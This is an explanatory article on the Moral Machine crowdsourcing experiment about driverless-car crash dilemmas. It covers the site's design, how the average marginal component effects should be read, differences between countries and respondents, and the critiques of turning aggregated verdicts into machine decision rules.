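# Crowdsourced moral intuitions as inputs to AI rules: the Moral Machine experiment and its critics

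## What was the Moral Machine, and why ask the public about machine ethics?

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016 to collect opinions on how a driverless car should behave in an unavoidable crash that will kill someone whatever the car does. Visitors looked at two pictured outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. A choice like this, given without reasons, is a dilemma verdict. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million such verdicts from 233 countries and territories. The project has since become the standard example in the debate over whether designers and lawmakers may base rules for AI systems in general on the quick moral opinions of very many people.

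In one dilemma from the site, the brakes of a driverless car suddenly fail in front of a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, the man, woman and boy inside it die. The visitor has to choose which group to spare. A visitor might spare the passengers because they are younger, because the pedestrians are breaking the law, because a car should protect the people inside it, or because staying on course seems less like killing than swerving does, and would make the same click in each case.

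### The trolley problem and driverless cars

The dilemma adapts the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people approve of flipping the switch. Far fewer approve of pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path when that is the only way to stop it, although this also kills one person to save five. Philosophers used such pairs of cases to test principles. Under the principle "minimise deaths", both actions are right, so anyone who judges them differently has to give up either the principle or one of the judgments. Psychologists, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*,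 used the cases to find out how people actually judge rather than how they should. Much of the dispute about the Moral Machine comes from moving between these two uses.

Driverless cars seemed to turn the puzzle into an engineering task. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes a truck driver in Ithaca, New York, who lost his brakes on a hill in 2014 and had to choose between hitting a group of construction workers and hitting a café. He steered into the café and killed a bartender. Nobody could have told him beforehand what to do. But people write a driverless car's software years before a crash, so what the car does in that moment follows from decisions they had time to consider.

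Critics say such a crash would almost never occur. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, told Scientific American that the scenarios are "plausible, but just barely", since they require a car to lose its brakes at high speed in a pedestrian zone. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* replies that ordinary driving involves a milder form of the same trade-off. A car in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk between them, and to its own passengers, by how much room it leaves on each side. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and Program B to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs would save 80 lives, but a manufacturer would still have to choose between them.

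That is a good answer to the charge that the problem is imaginary, but a weaker defence of the data. The site asked only about certain deaths, and a person who would trade one certain death for another might not trade small risks at the same rate. The 2020 article concedes that judgments about certain deaths do not settle how to distribute small risks, but offers them as a starting point for studying that question.

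### How the site worked

The team designed the site to spread widely. In his MIT master's thesis, *Moral Machine*, Awad (2017) writes that a platform meant to attract hundreds of thousands of users should be short, easy to enter and visually engaging. It should also offer a "personality mirror" that summarises users' answers and compares them with other people's. The site went live on 23 June 2016, in English only. Between November 2016 and March 2017 the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. People heard about the site by word of mouth and through popular YouTubers.

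Each session had 13 dilemmas. Each dilemma showed two drawings side by side, with the victims as icons, under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" A button marked "see description" opened a written account of who was in each group and what would happen to them, but visitors could answer from the pictures alone. There was no time limit. The software swapped the left and right positions at random and played a short animation between dilemmas to let visitors clear their minds.

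At the end, visitors saw which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most, and how much each factor seemed to weigh in their answers compared with the average user's. From October 2016, visitors could also fill in a survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. The survey included a question about how far they believed their decisions would be used to program driverless cars.

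The site varied nine factors. Six concerned who the possible victims were and how many there were, and three concerned the situation on the road.

| Factor | Contrast | Possible line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans or pets | 193,038 |
| Number | a group, or the same group plus one to four others | 1,168,629 |
| Age | younger or older | 461 |
| Gender | female or male | 791 |
| Fitness | fitter or less fit | 461 |
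| Social status | higher or lower, such as an executive or a homeless person | 58,547 |
| Intervention | stay on course or swerve | × 2 |
| Relation to the car | passengers or pedestrians | × 3 |
| Legality | crossing legally or illegally | × 3 |

Each session contained two dilemmas on each of the first six factors and a thirteenth in which the software drew both groups entirely at random. Awad and colleagues describe in their supplement how the software built the dilemmas. For age, it drew a group size between one and five, then filled the two sides with matched pairs: a boy against a man or an elderly man, a man against an elderly man, and the same for girls and women. The dilemma above has this form, with a man and a boy each set against an elderly man, and a woman against an elderly woman. Six kinds of pair in groups of one to five give 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 + 252 = 461 line-ups.

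The software then randomly set three other factors for each line-up: which group would die if the car did nothing (two possibilities), whether one group, the other or neither was inside the car (three), and whether there were no crossing signals, signals that made a given group's crossing legal, or signals that made it illegal (three). Each line-up therefore has 18 versions, so 1,421,927 line-ups produce 25,594,686 dilemmas, not counting the fully random ones.

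Dilemmas about number make up about four fifths of that space, and dilemmas about age a small fraction of one per cent. If the software had sampled evenly from the whole space, age would almost never have come up, and the rule of two dilemmas per factor prevents that. Randomising the dilemmas also solves the problem that one click could have four reasons behind it, at least for the crowd. One verdict cannot show whether age or jaywalking decided it, but over millions of verdicts the elderly are jaywalkers in some dilemmas and law-abiding in others, so the analyst can separate the two influences. This survey method, called conjoint analysis, varies many features at once and uses people's choices to infer how much each feature matters on average, but it cannot recover any individual's reasons.

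The 20 characters included a criminal, a homeless person, doctors and a pregnant woman, and the design sorted some of them into low, neutral and high "social value". The team explains in a footnote to the supplement that this means value as widely perceived. Although the site asked millions of people whether cars should discriminate on such a basis, the footnote adds that the team does not suggest that cars should, or endorse ranking some humans above others.

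### Why ask the public?

Iyad Rahwan, who led the group at MIT, told MIT News in *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* that the team had two aims from the start. It wanted to give people a simple way to join a public discussion, and to find out which factors they think a car should take into account.

One reason to ask the public was that no moral theory was ready for use. Awad and colleagues write that carmakers and policymakers were struggling with these dilemmas largely because no simple set of principles settles them. They give the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example of a set that fails to do so. In a later article, they add that ethicists and lawyers can identify moral hazards but rarely give advice that an engineer could program, while engineers cannot always describe what their systems do in terms that an ethicist could assess. Survey data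 would give both groups something specific to discuss.

The other argument is about public acceptance, and it would hold even if the ethicists agreed. A car that follows the correct moral theory does no good if people refuse to buy it or share the road with it. Driverless cars were expected to prevent a large share of road deaths, and estimates at the time of the accidents they could prevent were as high as 90 per cent, so a moral rule that frightened buyers away could cause more deaths than it prevented.

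*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer for the most moral way to program the car was 85. The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

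In the third survey (259 people), participants pictured themselves in the car, some with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale, even with a relative on board. But when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, they gave a median answer of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

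Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would like others to drive self-sacrificing cars but would rather ride in a protective one themselves. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, and the last two surveys tested how people would respond to one. In the fifth (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, including the one where an algorithm saved ten lives. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the government required to make the sacrifice. Regulation might therefore increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of a safer technology.

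The gap between approving of such a car and being willing to buy one appeared in several separate samples and with several ways of asking, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one questionnaire. The exact numbers are less reliable, because the samples were American and not representative, and nobody could buy such a car in 2015. The researchers also warned that early opinion on a new public issue might not last.

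The surveys also raise a difficulty that the Moral Machine's designers did not dwell on. If the reason for consulting the public is that buyers may reject the cars, the experiment should measure what buyers will accept. But according to the MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine* page, participants judge the dilemmas "as an outside observer", with neither themselves nor their families involved. Participants in the earlier surveys had given the generous answer when asked from that position. Azim Shariff, who worked on both projects, told Scientific American that the team did not know how preferences in an online game translate into behaviour. Awad and colleagues answer that behaviour is irrelevant, because a car can do what people think best on reflection, while a driver can only react. This is a reasonable defence of asking for moral opinions, but it gives no assurance that people will buy the car.

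### What the researchers claimed for policy

The team made fairly modest claims in print. Awad wrote in his thesis that the results "are not meant to provide a final prescription" for programming cars, but should be one input for regulators. The 2018 article warns policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what society prefers, because participants were self-selected and may not represent their countries. The team hoped governments would hold inclusive consultations of their own. Two years later, Awad and colleagues wrote more explicitly that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle ethical trade-offs. Knowing public opinion can help experts break a tie among themselves or prepare to explain a rule that most people will dislike.

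Other passages are bolder. The strongest preferences the 2018 article found were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, and it calls these three possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. It also looks forward to machines that "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community decides on. The accepted manuscript had a subtitle about "the Path to Universal Machine Ethics", which the published version dropped.

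The verdicts can be used to forecast public reaction or to help justify a rule. For a forecast, they need only be accurate and come from the right people. Using them to justify a rule requires an argument connecting what people prefer to what a car ought to do, and a bigger sample does not supply one.

### From intuitions to justified rules

Moral philosophy has a method for arguing from people's judgments about cases to general rules, and it depends on the kind of judgment used. A moral intuition is a moral judgment made without conscious reasoning. Many people immediately feel that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge and only afterwards look for a reason, sometimes without finding one that satisfies them.

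A considered judgment is one that a person makes, or continues to hold, with the relevant facts, time to think, and no evident bias or personal stake. These conditions distinguish it from an intuition, which may have the same content.

In reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit together, without automatically giving priority to either. Someone who would have the car spare a boy and kill an elderly man, but who also believes that every human life counts equally, has to resolve the conflict. She may decide that equal worth is compatible with giving the young a chance to live as long as the old have, or that her verdict came only from fondness for children and should be abandoned.

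Any such method is hard to apply to dilemma verdicts from a game, because it is difficult to tell whether they are considered judgments. The site set no time limit, so some visitors may have weighed each case with care while others clicked through to reach their personality profile, and the data don't distinguish between them. The site meets one condition for a considered judgment rather well, since visitors judged as outside observers with no personal stake. It also supplied the facts, but it stated who was in front of the car and who would die with a certainty that is impossible on a real road. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of technology, told Scientific American that this acknowledged shortcoming was fatal. That seems too harsh if the aim is only to find out which features influence people's judgments, since experiments routinely simplify, but it is a serious objection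 to using the verdicts to write rules.

The other problem is the forced-choice format, in which visitors had to pick one of two outcomes and could not say that a feature should be ignored. Awad and colleagues deliberately excluded options such as slowing down and stopping safely so that visitors had to make the hard decision, and they accept that the restricted answers are therefore not enough on their own to guide the programming of cars. A visitor who thought fitness should not matter could still act on that view, for instance by always letting the car go straight on, and over many dilemmas this would show up as no preference about fitness. But in the pooled data, that visitor would look the same as one who chose at random.

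Some visitors evidently thought that fitness and social value should carry no weight. The optional survey had sliders on which people could mark a factor as irrelevant. In the preliminary results that Awad reports, answers on these two factors split between people who would strictly favour the fitter or higher-ranked person and people who gave the factor no weight. Pooling millions of answers evens out carelessness, but it doesn't remove errors or prejudices that most visitors share. Reflective equilibrium would address such errors by having people reconsider their judgments, but Judge mode, the site's series of dilemmas, included no such step.

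## What did people choose, and what do the reported numbers mean?

When the Moral Machine set younger people against older ones, visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. Awad and colleagues report this result as an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49, which is the difference between the two groups' chances of being spared. They use the same measure for all nine of the site's factors. The 0.49 is easily misread as the share of visitors who favour the young, or as the share of verdicts that spared the younger group.

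### What an AMCE measures

An AMCE is how much changing one feature of a group changes the probability that people spare it, averaged over all the other features of the dilemma. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced it in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014) to study how people choose between political candidates, or between immigrants, who differ in many ways.

To write it as a formula, let Y be 1 if a visitor spares a group and 0 if not. Let T be the feature under study, with T = 1 for a young group and T = 0 for an old one. Let r be one complete setting of everything else: whether the group is in the car, whether it is crossing legally, whether it dies if the car stays on course, and who is on the other side. Then:

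AMCE = Σᵣ [E(Y | T = 1, r) − E(Y | T = 0, r)] × P(r)

For each setting, the formula takes the difference between how often visitors spare a young group and how often they spare an old one. It weights each difference by P(r), the frequency of that setting, and adds up the results. Because the settings were random, the analysts could compare plain averages, which they did with a simple linear regression.

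In the age dilemmas, a young group always faced an older one, so if visitors spared the young in a share p of these dilemmas, they spared the old in the remaining 1 − p. The difference between the two shares is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Setting this equal to the reported 0.49 gives p = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the young in roughly 75% of these dilemmas and the old in roughly 25%.

Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that they used only part of the data for three factors. They estimated the effect of legality from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, one crossing legally and the other illegally. They compared pedestrians with passengers only where the crossing had no signals, because passengers cannot jaywalk. For social status, they excluded dilemmas with doctors, criminals or pregnant women, so "higher status" in the published results means executives and "lower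 status" means homeless people.

The software also showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them. The team corrected for this by giving less weight to the more common kind, so that both kinds counted equally. But equal weights are no closer to the mix in real traffic, and if people care less about age when one group is jaywalking, an average over actual crashes would be different.

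The method assumes that a visitor's answer does not depend on earlier dilemmas or on which side of the screen a group appears. To test this, the team recalculated the effects for each of the 13 positions in a session and for each side of the screen. The differences were small and never changed the direction of a preference. The effects were larger among visitors who opened the written descriptions, so some of the others probably misread the icons, and the published figures may be slightly too low.

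### The nine effects

The table lists the effects from largest to smallest in the worldwide data. The ranges are approximate and cover the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The last column converts them into shares of verdicts with the 2p − 1 formula.

| Preference | Effect by country | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
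| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

The worldwide effect for staying on course was 0.06, meaning visitors let the car continue in 53 dilemmas out of 100. The distinction between acting and letting something happen matters a great deal in the philosophical literature on trolley problems, but it had the least influence of the nine factors. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues judged this preference and the preference for sparing pedestrians too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates.

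The order of the list depends partly on the design. The software never set young against young in an age dilemma, or men against men in a gender dilemma. Suppose half of each group's opponents in the age dilemmas had been the same age. A young group would then win 74.5% of its contests against old groups and, on average, half of its contests against other young groups, or about 62% overall. An old group would win about 38%, so the difference would be 0.245, half the published effect, even though nobody's views about age had changed.

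The team added a few such dilemmas late in the project but left them out of the main results. According to the supplement, including them with equal weight would halve the effects for species, age, fitness, status and gender, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the three effects that concern the situation on the road. Age would then probably rank below legality. The team had good reason to keep the dilemmas separate, since mixing them in would have reduced the effects of five factors but not the other four. But the claim that sparing the young is one of three "building blocks" for machine ethics depends on a ranking that another equally reasonable design could have changed.

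Awad and colleagues also ranked the characters, using only the fully random dilemmas in which one side consisted of a single character. Replacing an adult man or woman with a girl raised the character's probability of being spared by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16. The baby in a stroller ranked first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and just above the cat.

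The 2p − 1 formula does not work for these figures, because the other side of the dilemma could be anyone, including a group of five. Respondents would usually spare a group of five over either a girl or a man, so those dilemmas reduce the measured difference between the two. The girl's 0.15 and the 0.49 for age both describe a preference for the young, but they don't show that one preference is three times as strong as the other.

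### Differences between countries

The team calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries and measured how many standard deviations each one was from the average across countries. A clustering algorithm then started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups, which produced three large clusters.

The first cluster, which the team named Western, contains North America and many European countries with a Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox tradition. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and several territories that France governs or once governed.

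Visitors from the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference than others for sparing the young and people of higher status, while visitors from the Southern cluster had a stronger one. Southern visitors were also more inclined to spare women and fit people, and less inclined to spare humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

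These are differences of degree. Standard deviations make them look larger, because when all the countries are close together, a small difference from the average can be large in those units. The effect of age ranges from about 0.4 to about 0.6 across countries, which means visitors spared the young in around 70% of cases where that preference is weakest and 80% where it is strongest.

The estimates for countries with few respondents are also much less certain than the worldwide ones. Countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. If 101 people each complete one session, they give 202 verdicts on age. Even if all 202 were independent, the margin of error for the age effect would be about 0.12 in either direction, and the resulting interval would be wider than the whole range of estimates across countries.

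As a check, the team sorted the countries into nine clusters by their results and compared these with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on surveys about values. About 59% of the countries fell in a cluster where their own cultural group was the largest. Random assignment did far worse in 1,000 trials, so the match is real, but it is loose. For example, one cluster contained France, Hungary, Algeria and Mongolia.

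Awad and colleagues then looked for national characteristics that correlate with particular preferences. They measured the correlation with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings of countries agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| National characteristic | Preference | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Younger people | 0.43 | 87 |
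| Rule of law | Legal crossing | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Legal crossing | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival | Women | 0.29 | 104 |

The team suggests that people in individualistic cultures give more weight to the number of lives because their cultures stress the distinctive value of each person. Collectivistic cultures stress respect for older people, which would explain their weaker preference for sparing the young. People in countries with weak institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers, the team suggests, because they often see rules broken and rarely see anyone punished. Visitors from more unequal countries differed more in how they treated executives and homeless people, so the verdicts may reproduce local prejudice. Visitors were more willing to sacrifice men in countries where women do better on the index of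 women's health. The index combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which falls where parents abort or kill girls.

None of these correlations is strong, and the team does not claim to know their causes. It does offer them as evidence that the data are sound, along with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how far its answers on the site differ from American ones. The answers must contain information about culture, because random clicking would not correlate with independent measures of inequality or individualism. But if the site attracted the same unusual kind of person everywhere, countries could be ranked correctly even if every national figure was wrong.

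### Who answered

About 2.3 million self-selected people took part, many of them in more than one session. The best available evidence about the rest comes from the 492,921 who completed the demographic survey. Just over a quarter of these respondents were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

A large sample does not correct for unrepresentative respondents. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so chance can have had little effect on the figure. But the standard error only measures how much the result would vary if the same kind of people answered again, and it would be just as small if every visitor had been a male engineering student.

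The team argues that its visitors resemble the population that matters most, the internet-connected enthusiasts who know about driverless cars and are likely to buy them first. This is a fair point for forecasting early sales, but a much weaker justification for a rule about whom a car should kill. The people at risk include pedestrians who will never own such a car. They also include old people, who were scarce among the respondents and whom the respondents tended to sacrifice to save the young.

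#### Reweighting the American sample

The team used post-stratification to test how much the imbalance mattered for the United States. It divided the American survey-takers into 300 cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five), and compared them with 15 million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. It then weighted each respondent's answers by their cell's share of the census data divided by its share of the Moral Machine data. If older women without a degree make up 5% of the population but only 0.5% of the respondents, each woman's answers get a weight of ten.

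The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of the 300 cells, and the other 20 covered less than 4% of the census data. Reweighting changed the five largest effects only slightly and kept them in the same order. The only clear change was in the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was already weak.

This is good evidence that the overrepresentation of young, educated men did not produce the main American results, but it cannot show that the results hold for Americans in general. The method assumes that people who play an online game about fatal car crashes make the same judgments as people of the same age, sex, income and education who don't play it. The supplement calls this a strong assumption. Weighting cannot correct for characteristics that the survey did not measure, such as enthusiasm for technology. The team did not repeat this analysis for the other 129 countries, where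 visitors may have been even less typical, especially while the site was only in English.

The worldwide averages also depend on how countries are weighted. The team weighted each country by the number of verdicts it supplied, which gives the United States a large influence. It also considered weighting all countries equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting them by population, which would let a few very large countries dominate. It describes all three options as justifiable and open to criticism. The choice between them can't be made on statistical grounds, because it depends on how much say each nation should have.

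#### Did any group disagree?

The team also split the survey-takers into two groups by each of six characteristics. None of the nine preferences reversed in any of the 12 groups. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, though women did so more strongly. When the team analysed all six characteristics together, every difference was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variations are theoretically important but "not essential information for policymakers".

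The result makes it unlikely that a more balanced set of visitors would have reversed the main findings. Equalising the numbers of men and women, for instance, would move each effect only about halfway towards the women's figure. But the conclusion for policymakers does not follow, because visitors still disagreed, even if the disagreement was spread across the population. They spared the older group in 25% of the age dilemmas, and the survey shows only that these dissenting verdicts did not come mainly from one age group, sex or party.

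Evidence from other samples is mixed. Bonnefon and colleagues' earlier surveys of paid participants also found a preference for saving more lives. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* used the division into Eastern, Southern and Western countries to study the classic trolley cases. It found that features of the situation influenced judgments in all three regions, but it did not test the figures for age or status. The results on personal features are less well supported. In *Life and death decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 843 Americans from an online panel a version of the question that did not force a choice, and 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

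### Why an average effect is not a majority

A positive AMCE for sparing women does not imply that most people prefer to spare women. A simple case with two features shows why.

Suppose two groups can differ only in gender and size. Each is all male or all female, and either large or small. A computer chooses each group's gender and size by separate coin tosses, so both groups can have the same gender, the same size, or both. Of the people judging, 40% consider only gender and spare women. The other 60% spare the larger group, or the men if the groups are the same size. Anyone whose rule doesn't decide between the groups tosses a coin.

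A female group faces men half the time, and the 40% always spare it then. The other half of the time it faces other women, and they spare it in half of those cases. They therefore spare a female group 75% of the time overall and, by the same reasoning, a male group 25% of the time. The difference, +0.5, is their AMCE for women.

For the 60%, gender makes no difference in the half of the dilemmas where one group is larger. In the other half they spare a female group 25% of the time and a male group 75%, a difference of −0.5. Over all dilemmas their AMCE is therefore −0.25. The average for the whole population is:

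0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.25) = 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05

The result favours women, although 60% of the people would spare men whenever gender was the only difference. This happens because the average gives stronger preferences more weight, and gender decides every mixed dilemma for the minority but only some for the majority.

Political scientists often read an AMCE as evidence of what most voters want. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that it can indicate the opposite, even when every respondent is perfectly rational.

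Defenders of the measure, including its inventors, accept the mathematics but consider its sensitivity to the strength of preferences an advantage. Real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. Most voters are right-handed, and perhaps nearly all of them would choose a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one. That preference would affect no election, because voters care far more about other things. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, as it should be. On this view, an AMCE is the average effect of a feature on a candidate's share of the vote. In the example, a randomly drawn candidate would gain five percentage points by being a woman. The defenders add that a typical conjoint experiment cannot measure what share of people prefer a given feature, because each respondent answers too few questions.

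Both sides are right, but about different questions. Someone who wants to know how many people would approve of the outcome of a randomly chosen crash needs the average effect. But lawmakers considering a tie-breaking rule, such as "if all else is equal, spare the women", need to know what people want when all else is equal. In the example, relying on the average would lead them to a rule that 60% of the public opposes.

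The example does not carry over directly to the Moral Machine, whose gender dilemmas always set men against an equal number of women. With no difference in group size, the 60% would always have spared the men. Visitors as a whole would have spared women in 40% of the dilemmas, for an AMCE of 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.20. The negative sign would have matched the majority's preference for sparing men.

The same problem arises with the features that did vary within those dilemmas. Suppose that the 60% decide by legality and spare the men only when legality does not separate the groups. Consider dilemmas between male and female pedestrians, with equal weight on three cases: no signals, only the women crossing legally, and only the men crossing legally. The 60% now spare the women in one case out of three. The other 40% always spare the women, so the overall share of decisions sparing women is 0.4 + 0.6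 × 1/3 = 0.6, which gives an AMCE of +0.20. This is well within the range that countries showed for gender, yet most of the population would again spare the men if the groups differed only in gender.

Such a reversal is harder to produce when the effect is large. If people rank features in order of priority, as in these examples, and most of them prefer the old, then the effect for the young can approach 0.5 but not reach it. To reach 0.49, nearly everyone in the minority would have to spare the young every time, while the majority hardly ever let age influence a choice. It would be odd to say that such a majority preferred the old. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the results on species, number and age. It is serious for gender and fitness, where the effects are small, and for the ranking of individual characters, where the software drew the opposing group at random.

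Even the figure for age, though, could arise without most people favouring the young. If 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age because they thought it should not count, the young would survive in 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 74.5% of the dilemmas, the observed figure. The result would be the same if everyone thought age should count, with 74.5% of visitors always sparing the young and the rest always sparing the old. A session contained only two dilemmas designed to test age, too few to tell which kind of person had answered them.

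## How can millions of verdicts be turned into one decision rule?

An average effect does not settle what a car should do when a girl is jaywalking and two elderly men are inside the car. Someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines many people's preferences into one decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built one from 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 people to automate such decisions. Three of them, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, also belonged to the Moral Machine team. The group intended its system as a last resort, for crashes that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle.

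### From clicks to a rule

The Moral Machine had already completed the first step, collecting the comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 numbers: the number of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

In the second step they fitted a list of 23 weights, β, to each visitor's answers. Multiplying each feature of an outcome x by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome a score, written β·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to every score and assumes that the visitor picks whichever outcome comes out higher. The probability of preferring x to another outcome z is then:

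P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The fitted weights are those that make the visitor's answers most probable.

Suppose a visitor's weights are −0.9 for each girl killed and −0.4 for each elderly man killed, and nothing else differs between the outcomes. Killing one elderly man scores 0.5 higher than killing one girl, so she spares the girl with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If sparing the girl would kill two elderly men, the difference shrinks to 0.1 and the probability to 54%. If it would kill three, the difference is −0.3 and the probability is 38%.

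The third step replaces all 1.3 million lists of weights with their average, β̄, because a car has a fraction of a second to decide and cannot evaluate a million models in that time. Ideally, the summary would reproduce the whole population's mix of rankings for any set of outcomes, but the researchers found no straightforward way to calculate that. They matched scores instead, and proved that the plain average of the weights comes closest to the average of everyone's scores.

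In the last step, at the moment of decision, the car calculates β̄·x for each available outcome and takes the highest.

The model adds the weights together, which keeps fitting fast enough for millions of people. But this means the penalty for crossing illegally is the same for a child as for an adult, so the 23 weights cannot express the ordinary view that adults are responsible for jaywalking but children should be excused.

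### Why the choice of voting rule seems not to matter

Taking the highest score doesn't look much like voting. There are many voting rules, and they can disagree about the same ballots. Plurality counts first places. The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking, and Copeland's rule counts how many other options each option beats head to head. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that under their model the choice between these rules makes no difference. The outcome with the highest average score is a winner, or at least tied for first, under any rule that meets three conditions:

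- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all the options alike.
- Monotonicity: moving an option up in people's rankings never hurts it.

The proof treats the summary model as an imaginary electorate. Each voter ranks the outcomes by their average scores plus random noise of the voter's own. If outcome a has a higher average score than outcome b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. The proof pairs each ranking that favours b with its swapped version. The paired rankings treat a and b identically, so they give a neutral rule no basis for preferring either. The remaining rankings all favour a, and adding them cannot make a monotonic rule choose b and reject a.

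The proof is sound, but it applies to the imaginary electorate, which has one set of average scores and whose members differ only by random noise of equal size. Real populations have camps that rank outcomes differently. Suppose a third of people rank three outcomes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever outcome wins, a majority would have preferred another. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended the theorem to weaker conditions and found that many well-known rules still select the same outcome. They also showed that several of those rules fail the same conditions once preferences are unrestricted, because cycles like this one can occur. A model that gives each outcome a single number cannot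 contain a cycle, so the agreement between voting rules comes from the model and may not hold for the verdicts.

Cycles need at least three options, and the Moral Machine offered two. But even with two options, the imaginary majority can differ from the real one. Suppose two voters slightly prefer outcome A, each scoring it 0.2 higher than outcome B, while a third strongly prefers B, scoring it 1 higher than A. On average, B scores 0.2 higher, so the car chooses B even though two of the three voters prefer A.

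The AMCE raises the same issue about strength of preference, and some people will think B is the right answer. But the model doesn't measure strength directly. It infers strength from consistency, so a visitor who applies one rule without exception gets large weights, and a visitor who hesitates between considerations gets small ones. Averaging then gives the rigid visitor more influence, though the data contain no evidence that she cares more or has thought about it for longer.

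### How accurate is the system?

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second and third steps separately. To test how well individual weights could be fitted, they invented 20 voters with known weights on ten features, generated comparisons from those weights, and checked how often the recovered weights picked the same winner among five options as the true ones. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features instead of ten, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

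The real data were thinner, with about 14 comparisons per visitor to fit 23 weights. With so few answers, many different lists of weights will usually fit a visitor's choices perfectly, and the data cannot show which list is hers. The group acknowledged that 14 comparisons may be too few and pointed to later work on the same data that predicted individual choices better. That work assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so other visitors' answers could help estimate each visitor's weights.

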